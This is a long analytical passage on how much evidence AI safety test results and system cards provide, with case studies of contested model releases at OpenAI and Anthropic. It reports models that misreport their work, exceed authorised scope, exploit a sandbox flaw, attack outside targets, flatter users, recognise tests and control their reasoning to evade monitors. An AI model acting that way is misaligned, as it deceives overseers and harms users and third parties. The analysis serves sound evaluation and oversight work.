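A single failure can make the other passes more convincing. If a model passes nine of the ten tests, the ratio is about 0.03, compared with 0.16 for ten passes, because the failure shows that a model can fail these tests. This assumes that the failure matters only as evidence about the model's general quality. A failure in which the model explained how to make a nerve agent would be decisive by itself.

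Testers can get the same reassurance more safely by running all ten tests on a model they know is unsafe. If it fails even one, they can rule out a bug that passes everything, and the ratio for the new model's ten passes returns to 0.0016. However, this check would not reveal a cause of false passes that affects only the new model, such as an ability to recognise tests.

### Agreement between tests

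A common cause rarely explains all the passing results, as a broken grader could. Researchers usually look for common causes by checking whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. The results are hard to interpret because two good tests of the same property should also agree. Agreement is a bad sign only if it comes from something the tests share other than safety.

General ability could explain many passing results at once. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then correlated this measure of capability with the models' safety scores. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. A model that knows the right moral answer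 can pass ETHICS whether or not it would act on that answer. A more capable model could therefore pass several such tests without being any safer, and its developer could present the results as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

Capability did not explain every result, even in 2024. More capable models were somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks and much more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. On the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation with capability was 0.77 for disambiguated questions but −0.37 for ambiguous ones.

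In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, perhaps because of BBQ's disambiguated questions. If a developer reports good scores on BBQ and on a reasoning test, the two results may therefore measure much the same thing. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

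The link with capability can also depend on how researchers score the test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of 0.71 between R-Judge and a general-knowledge test when the R-Judge score gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe behaviour, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe cases. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so correlations from a few models deserve little trust.

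Tests can also have automated judges in common. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they were meant to measure the same thing. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the refusal tests that used a judge.

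The judges may still have been right. Tests with a judge also ask for free-text answers, and models may behave differently when they write freely. But if ten tests use the same judge, any mistake it makes can affect all ten. Nguyen and colleagues found wide gaps between judges, which suggests that such mistakes can be large.

### Eight benchmarks and three tendencies

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied the overlap between safety benchmarks more directly. They estimated each model's ability on eight benchmarks, then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying tendencies that could account for many scores. In the 134 models with complete results, one tendency explained 47% of the variation and three together explained 77%.

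Fonseca Rivera and colleagues called the three tendencies refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. These names are only labels for patterns in the scores, and they could not clearly determine whether there were two tendencies or three. The overlap between some benchmarks is clearer. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89.

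The same models tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which contains harmless requests that look harmful. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench therefore seem to give high scores for caution as well as good judgement. A model that refused anything suspicious would pass both, so the second pass would add little evidence to the first.

In the running example, eight independent passes would give a ratio of 0.006. If the eight benchmarks formed three groups, and the tests in each group always passed or failed together, eight passes would count as only three independent passes and the ratio would be 0.15. The true ratio is probably somewhere between these, since the tests in a group do not always pass or fail together and some of the groups are related.

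Passing results add up to a strong case only if the tests bear on the same claim and one test can be wrong without the others being wrong too. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often ranked models quite differently, perhaps because they measure different parts of a broad subject. Passing tests of different things supports several narrow claims, but is not strong evidence for any one of them. Good results on privacy and self-harm, for example, provide hardly any evidence about whether a model will attack other computers.

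### Training towards the test

Models can also pass several tests because their training resembled those tests. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to disclose that the training data had included public test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. The reported scores came from other questions, so the model had not simply memorised the answers, but it may have been familiar with the style of the questions.

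In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) show that the effect of a benchmark's style can spread across its categories. They trained three small open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, then tested them on the whole benchmark, with different gender questions from those used in training. Accuracy rose in every category, including age, religion and nationality, by an average of 14.5% for Mistral, 7.6% for Llama and 3.7% for Qwen.

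The improvements in each category all came from one round of training on the same kind of question, so they aren't separate evidence of fairness, though a reader who saw only the new scores might count them that way. Part of Mistral's gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which it had often failed to do before.

The overall gains also hid some losses. On ambiguous questions about physical appearance, accuracy fell significantly in all three models. It also fell for sexual orientation and disability, though significantly only in Llama. Researchers use the term "bias spillover" for cases where an attempt to reduce one bias changes how a model treats other groups. Overall accuracy still rose because large gains on the disambiguated questions outweighed the losses on the ambiguous ones. This is a simpler explanation than Simpson's paradox, to which Paraschou and colleagues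 compare their result.

The study measured accuracy, not BBQ's bias scores, so it does not show that the new errors followed stereotypes. The training may just have made the models more likely to name someone. Even so, a developer who fixes a gender problem and reruns only the gender test could miss a new problem elsewhere. Passing results from different versions of a model do not add up to a strong case, because there may be no single version that would pass every test.

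### Tests that nearly every model passes

When nearly all models pass a test, a pass is weaker evidence of safety, even if the tests are independent. Suppose that 95% of acceptable models still pass, but so do 94% of unsafe ones. An unsafe model is then 0.90 times as likely as an acceptable one to pass ten such tests, so ten passes lower a 50% chance that the model is unsafe only to 47%. It would take about 61 such passes to provide as much evidence as one pass on the original test before it became saturated.

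Several tests in recent system cards are saturated. OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests from its card for GPT-6 Astra because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 99.99% on another test that OpenAI describes as saturated, which measures whether users can override a developer's instructions. For ordinary harmful requests, OpenAI now uses difficult conversations based on real use because models were doing too well on its earlier questions. Replacing old tests makes a pass more informative, but it also makes new models harder to compare with those from a few years ago.

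Saturation can also make a bad result hard to interpret. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored within the range the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the model was trying to influence simulated people.

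A test that every released model does well on may still be able to catch a serious fault, but developers would have to confirm this by running it on models they know are unsafe.

### Selective publication

The calculations so far assume that readers see every result. If a developer instead runs 20 independent tests and publishes ten passes without mentioning the other results, the evidence is much weaker. An unsafe model has a 59% chance of passing at least ten of the 20, and an acceptable model is almost certain to, so the ratio is 0.59 instead of 0.0016. Even if the developer runs only 12 tests and can leave out up to two failures, the ratio is about 0.02, which makes the evidence 12 times weaker than ten passes with no results left out.

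Developers largely choose what to put in their system cards, and some disclose more than others. In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator thezvi found OpenAI's card for that model less forthcoming than Anthropic's. This does not show that OpenAI hid bad results, and there appears to be no systematic study of how often developers hide them.

Both companies publish some results they would presumably rather not have. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models did, and that it was less honest under pressure. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Retiring a saturated test also removes a good score from the card, which a company that only wanted to look safe would not do. But an outsider who does not know how many tests a company ran cannot work out how much evidence its passes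 provide.

### Different kinds of evidence

Defenders of system cards can reply that, as well as testing models, developers monitor them in use, investigate incidents, inspect their internal activity and invite outsiders to look for faults. A bug in a grading program would not affect an incident report. A model's internal activity might still show that it recognized a test, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

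The same number of passes can make a much stronger case if they come from different kinds of evidence. In the table, each kind of evidence has a 10% chance of a defect that lets every model pass, and the defects are independent.

| Ten passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All from one kind of evidence | 0.158 | 14% |
| Five from each of two kinds | 0.026 | 2.5% |
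| Two from each of five kinds | 0.006 | 0.6% |

These gains shrink quickly if a single defect can affect more than one kind of evidence. With two kinds, a further 2% chance of a defect that affects both would raise the ratio from 0.026 to 0.056.

Outside evidence about a model can differ from its developer's own, as it did for Astra. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But AISI found supply-chain attacks in its own simulations. More tests like OpenAI's might have produced more passes without revealing those attacks.

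Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 combines more kinds of evidence, drawn from training data, the model's internal activity, and its behaviour in tests and in staff use. An outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity. But the model's skill at controlling its written reasoning could weaken several of these kinds of evidence at once, because it might help the model get past both the tests and the monitors.

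A safety case should show explicitly how its evidence supports its conclusion. Its writers start with the claim they want to support, for example that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a stated use. They divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. How the evidence combines depends on the structure of the argument. If three independent claims must all be true and each has a 95% chance of being true, the argument has about an 86% chance of holding. Adding another uncertain claim that must also be true lowers that chance.

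When safeguards back one another up, however, the harm occurs only if all of them fail. If three safeguards each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in 8,000 if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 5% if a single cause could defeat them all. The strength of the case therefore depends largely on the reasons for thinking the safeguards would fail independently, which a list of passing tests does not provide.

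The format cannot make the results independent, and the probabilities will often be guesses, but it does give a critic specific claims to challenge. OpenAI requires a written dissent for training runs, and whoever writes it could start by looking for a common cause behind the results.

### Registering tests in advance

Developers could remove most of the doubt about selective publication by registering their tests before running them. They would give an outside body a list of the tests, the judges, the number of attempts and the pass marks, then publish every result for the version they release. They could still add tests later if they labelled them as additions. They could send confidential results to outside assessors and publish the number withheld.

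*Safety, or Just Capability?* shows why the timing matters. Across seven models, scores on two agent-safety benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The researchers wrote down plans before each stage, but without independent timestamps, and they had seen earlier results when they planned later stages. They therefore describe all their analyses as exploratory.

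To find out whether the tests share a defect, which registration would not reveal, developers would need to run the whole set on models they know are unsafe and publish how often each model passes every test. One such model is enough to expose a grader that passes every answer, but developers would need more models to detect a cause that affects only some of them, such as the ability to recognise tests. If the ten tests in the running example were independent, probably none of 30 unsafe models would pass them all, but about three would if one unsafe model in ten could recognise every test and behave well throughout.

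Short tests would make it practical to test many unsafe models, at least on benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three tests of 25 questions each could estimate the three tendencies behind their eight benchmarks, using under 2% of the questions. Tests this short would miss rare failures.

The same study also tried to detect models that change their behaviour during a test. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, sometimes only on certain questions. They then checked for implausible patterns, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, and compared each model's results with its earlier ones. Together, the two checks caught at least 94% of the altered runs. A model that had learned to evade such checks might be harder to catch, so a full study should include some unsafe models trained to evade them.

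## Cases in which release decisions and test results parted

Test results can influence a release only if they are ready in time and the people deciding consider them. In several known cases, a company released a model before its reviewers had assessed it or despite an unwelcome finding. In others, a committee, a company or a government held back a model shortly before its release or restricted access to it afterwards.

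Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the company's non-profit mission. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, former staff and directors described safety reviews that companies normally keep private. On 18 May the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge adopted this finding and dismissed the claims, and that Musk plans to appeal. The court therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had neglected safety. The testimony about the reviews is sworn, but it comes mostly from witnesses whom one side chose.

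### Reviews skipped or squeezed

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for human-level AI until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before the board had evaluated it.

Microsoft seems to have decided to run the test by itself. The Indian news site Madhyamam, summarising an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. It also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which seems to conflict with the claim that OpenAI gave advice, unless "leadership" means the directors. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft's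 reasons for going ahead are unclear.

According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell objected that the company needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful, and to have safety processes it knew people were reliably following. Campbell did not think the model itself posed a huge risk.

Campbell's two statements are consistent, because a habit of skipping reviews is riskier than skipping one. Suppose 2% of the models that staff judge to be low-risk are in fact unsafe. Skipping one review then carries a 2% chance of releasing an unsafe model, which many people would accept. If the company skips reviews for 20 such models, the chance of releasing at least one unsafe model is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Reviewing all 20 would reduce that to about 4% if the reviews caught nine in ten unsafe models. Skipping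 a review because the risk is low is also circular, since the review is supposed to establish whether the risk is low.

Microsoft took more than three years to confirm that it had used GPT-4 in India. It at first denied this and confirmed it only after The New Yorker's investigation appeared in 2026. Fortune (2023) had reported in February 2023 that users in India appeared to have come across Bing's chatbot months earlier, although nobody has shown that this was the same test. Meanwhile, in a document for the UK government, Microsoft had described the joint board as a process for reviewing models before their first release or later deployment, and said that the companies had put GPT-4 through it. That may well be true, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the main launch, but a reader would naturally have concluded that no member of the public had used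 the model before the review.

A board can't ask for a model's test results if it doesn't know the model is in use. TechCrunch lists the episode among the red flags that led OpenAI's non-profit board to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023. McCauley testified that the directors did not trust the information they were getting enough to make informed decisions with it.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, also testified at the trial about a second model. In a video deposition, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*; Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Testifying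 six days later, Altman denied trying to deceive the board and described what had happened with the directors as misunderstandings.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but the judge had told jurors not to treat lawyers' claims as facts. It remains unclear whether the safety board examined the model. Murati's testimony supports the narrower claim that she, the chief technology officer, believed she had received a false reason for skipping a review.

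Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that if Molo's version were true, a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who paid for it. A harmless outcome shows that the company was either right about that model or lucky, and the board also has to oversee the next model.

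A company can also allow very little time for a review. Before the first launch of GPT-4o in 2024, an OpenAI representative realised that testing time would be tight. In an account carried by the Sun Journal, the representative described agreeing with Murati and other leaders on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. Staff rehearsed the tests for weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

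Hurried tests are more likely to miss things, even when the team has rehearsed them. But the fallback of launching the older version was a good idea because it made a bad result easier to act on. If releasing an unsafe model would be 10 times as bad as a delay, and launching the older version only a fifth as bad, then releasing the unsafe model would be 50 times as bad as using the fallback. The company therefore has reason to hold the new version back on much weaker evidence than if its only alternative were a delay. A team with a launch date and no fallback has to argue for cancelling the event.

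### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some of OpenAI's reviewers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o before the company released it in April 2025. OpenAI described what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users even when doing so is dishonest or against their interests. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

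The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. However, some expert testers who had talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it.

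OpenAI had to choose between the test metrics and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later called the launch the wrong decision.

The good results were misleading because the scores in subjects such as mathematics and coding did not measure flattery, and the A/B test favored it, since people tend to enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI thinks that the training had a similar flaw. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

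A hypothetical example shows how much testers' vague impressions can add to an A/B test. Suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and that 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones win their A/B test. A win then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 13%. If testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones, their unease raises that chance further, to about 43%. But if they also feel uneasy about 40% of sound updates, the chance rises only to about 16%, and launching could be reasonable.

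OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so outsiders cannot tell how reliably their unease predicts a bad update, even if it is easy to side with them in hindsight. A company that wants to use testers' impressions as evidence needs to record them, including the false alarms.

OpenAI's ability to withdraw the update also matters. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it within days, which limits the damage and makes it more defensible to launch on mixed evidence. But restoring the previous version could not undo all the harm, such as harm to someone who stopped taking medication or left a job that weekend with the model's encouragement.

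Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good, and to add tests for sycophancy, the fault users had found. The first promise is more useful against unfamiliar faults, but it depends on someone being willing to stop a release because of an impression.

### A high manipulation score that Anthropic called inconclusive

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored high on a manipulation test when run without its safeguards, a more concrete result than the testers' vague unease about GPT-4o. Anthropic released the model anyway in September 2026. In the system card, it called the score inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people the model was trying to influence were simulated.

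If Anthropic would have accepted a reassuringly low score from the same test, it may simply have been choosing the convenient reading. But only one of its two objections has to apply to low scores as well as high ones.

High and low scores can justifiably be treated differently when a test is saturated, meaning that most models score high whether or not they are dangerous. Suppose that 95% of models capable of dangerous manipulation score in the worrying range, along with 85% of models that aren't capable of it. If a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous before the test, a high score raises that chance to only 53%, because the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. A low score has a ratio of 0.05/0.15, or one third, and lowers the chance to 25%. Anthropic could therefore have ignored a high score and taken some comfort from a low one without being inconsistent.

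Simulated people may be easier or harder to influence than real people, so a test score could overstate or understate the danger. Unless Anthropic knows which, the objection that the people were simulated should weaken its confidence in a good score as much as in a bad one.

Anthropic's earlier system cards could show whether the company gives its warning about simulated people only when a score is unfavorable. If an older model scored below the range on the same test, the company may have given the same warning, or it may have presented the score as reassuring.

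If a company accepts every good score and finds a reason to dismiss every bad one, it will release every model, so its decision to release one is no evidence that the model is safe, however good the test is. One discounted score is far too little evidence that Anthropic works this way. Its openness also counts in its favour, since it could have hidden the problem by leaving the test out of the card.

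Even if discounting the result was justified, it was not evidence that the model was safe. When a test is inconclusive, the release decision rests on prior beliefs, safeguards and any other evidence. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic applied the stricter protections without being certain that Claude Opus 5 needed them. It could have explained why the doubt about manipulation did not call for the same caution. Replacing the test would also help, because a test will not affect future releases if nearly every new model fails it and the company disregards the failures.

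### Delays and a cancellation at OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit board, testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. It had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information or data before its final review, Kolter said, and there had been no pushback. *Not For Private Gain*, a September 2026 report by two advocacy groups, quotes the exchange from the trial transcript.

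The committee delayed some models while it waited for data it had requested. It held them up because the evidence was incomplete, and did not need a failed test to do so. In India, by contrast, Microsoft went ahead without a review.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models Kolter meant, when the delays happened or how long they lasted. A formal request could have followed an alarming test result or a missing document. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it encouraging that the committee has used its powers but asks OpenAI to disclose how. It also points out that the committee consists of part-time directors, with no public sign of dedicated staff. They may therefore depend on the company to tell them what to worry about. The groups could not establish, for instance, whether anyone had told the committee about containment failures before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

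Kolter was a witness for the defence and, as a director, has an interest in showing that the board's oversight works. According to KTVU, Kolter also testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety and that the company had not, in Kolter's experience, put profit first. The claim about two formal requests deserves more weight than the one about profit, because it is specific and internal records could disprove it. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so the requests presumably fell within a period of about 21 months. Readers cannot judge whether two is a lot without knowing how many models the committee reviewed in that time.

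On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and that it was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies the two evaluations on which the model had done worse than its predecessor, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

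In this case the decision followed the tests, against the company's commercial plans. The combination of faults also explains why OpenAI might have been stricter than it was with GPT-4o. A user can correct an agent that exceeds its instructions if it reports this honestly, and an agent that misreports its work does less harm if it stays within its instructions. An agent with both faults can take unauthorised actions without the user knowing.

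OpenAI gave no scores with its explanation and did not say what standard the model had to meet, so it is harder to judge how far short the model fell. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he acknowledged that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm, and a carmaker would be expected to know how often the brakes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford, who also welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, wanted a way to determine how the company had reached it.

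A comparison with the previous model is also an odd standard for safety. On the day of the cancellation, AISI published the simulations in which GPT-6 Astra had attacked outside targets. If GPT-6 Astra was the predecessor in Jain's comparison, a new model could do better and still be unsafe. The same standard would have blocked a good enough model if the predecessor had been exceptionally careful. Comparisons are useful for spotting problems in training, but a release decision also needs a limit that doesn't change with each new model.

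Cancelling may have been easier because OpenAI already had a model on the market that was less than four weeks old, so it was giving up an update and not its only competitive product. That model served the same purpose as the fallback version in 2024. OpenAI still lost something by cancelling, and Jackson thought it deserved a fair bit of credit. But the decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the failed model were its first real answer to a competitor's model.

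By December AISI was reporting on tests of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer can train a model that has failed two evaluations until it passes them, but Barez warned that this doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Showing that the cancellation led to a safer model would require improvement on tests that OpenAI had not used to diagnose or correct the fault.

### The government order of June 2026

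Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by 9 June 2026. According to the Lawfare article on licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw them, and the models returned on 1 July. Anthropic told customers that it was suspending access, apologised for the disruption and said it was working to restore the models, but did not give a reason for the suspension.

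The test results Anthropic published at launch were mostly good. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. Professional red teams had not found one on long tasks either. One outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. In Anthropic's automated assessment, Fable 5 showed about as little misaligned behaviour as Opus 4.8.

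AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial period of testing. Anthropic reported this and said that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. The company aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could catch attackers before they used one widely.

A government official could reasonably have drawn a different conclusion from these results. If every hour of the bug bounty had the same independent chance of success, the rule of three would put the upper bound on that chance at about 0.3%, or one universal jailbreak in 333 hours. At that rate, ten attackers working 40 hours a week would find one in less than a week on average. The true rate may be far lower, and hours of red teaming are not independent trials. Still, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak cannot rule out that a small, determined group would find one, and AISI's progress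 suggests that skilled attackers may need less time than most.

The jailbreak results also provide little evidence about Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched without Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic mainly protected it against misuse by limiting access to selected organisations, initially those that defend important software and infrastructure. Whether that is enough depends on who those organisations are and how well they guard their access, and a red team that attacks the model's classifiers does not test either.

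The government has not published its reasons for the order, so this shows only that officials could have had grounds for it. They may have known of a weakness that Anthropic had missed. Export controls are mainly about which foreign users can obtain a technology, so officials may have cared more about who had access than about any test. The incidents involving Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests in July do not vindicate the order, because they happened after the models had returned and in tests for which AISI had disabled some safety filters.

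The models' return is just as hard to interpret. If Anthropic fixed a fault or showed officials new evidence during those 19 days, then testing and review worked after the release. If neither the models nor the evidence changed, either the withdrawal or the return was probably a mistake, or the reasons had little to do with safety. Even a short public summary of what changed would help developers and users tell which of these happened.

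### How the cases came to light

The cases reached the public in different ways, which affects what anyone can conclude from them as a group.

| Case | Outcome | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Deployed before review | Press investigation and court testimony |
| Model said to need no review | Whether a review followed is unclear | Court testimony |
| GPT-4o update | Released despite testers' doubts | Users' complaints, then OpenAI's account |
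| Mythos 5.1 manipulation score | Released after the score was discounted | Anthropic's system card |
| Two formal requests at OpenAI | Delay requested | Court testimony |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Wall Street Journal report, then OpenAI's confirmation |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn for 19 days | Notice to customers |

Companies and governments have overridden test results and release plans, sometimes to release a model and sometimes to withhold it. The table cannot show which is more common, because the two kinds of case may become public at different rates. Suppose companies released 40 models against their testers' advice and 5% of these cases became public, while they stopped four releases and half of those became public. Outsiders would see two of each and might conclude that they were equally common, although releases against advice were ten times as common.

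Cancelled releases are plausibly more likely to become public than ignored warnings, because a company can earn praise for cancelling a release but has good reason to keep quiet about ignoring a warning. But a cancellation may also go unreported if staff abandon a model after an early test, before anyone has announced a launch date.

The trial record is selective because Musk's lawyers looked for reviews that OpenAI had skipped, and OpenAI's lawyers looked for evidence that its safeguards worked. Neither side had much reason to ask about ordinary releases in which a model passed its tests and went out on schedule. All the cases in the table concern OpenAI or Anthropic models, which may reflect who faced a lawsuit and who publishes long system cards. Their absence from the table is therefore not good evidence that Google or Meta overrides its testers more or less often.

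Such cases can also take years to become public. Microsoft confirmed the Indian test more than three years after the first reports of an early chatbot there, so a review that a company skipped in 2026 might not become public until the end of the decade. A lack of known recent cases therefore would not show that companies had improved.

To estimate how often release decisions go against test results, researchers would need a list of every release a company considered, what its reviewers recommended, and what the company then did. OpenAI could supply part of this in the annual public report on its mission that it promised when it restructured. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state in that report when and how the Safety and Security Committee required safeguards or delayed or stopped a model. The report would also need to give the number of models the committee reviewed, including those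 it cleared without objection.
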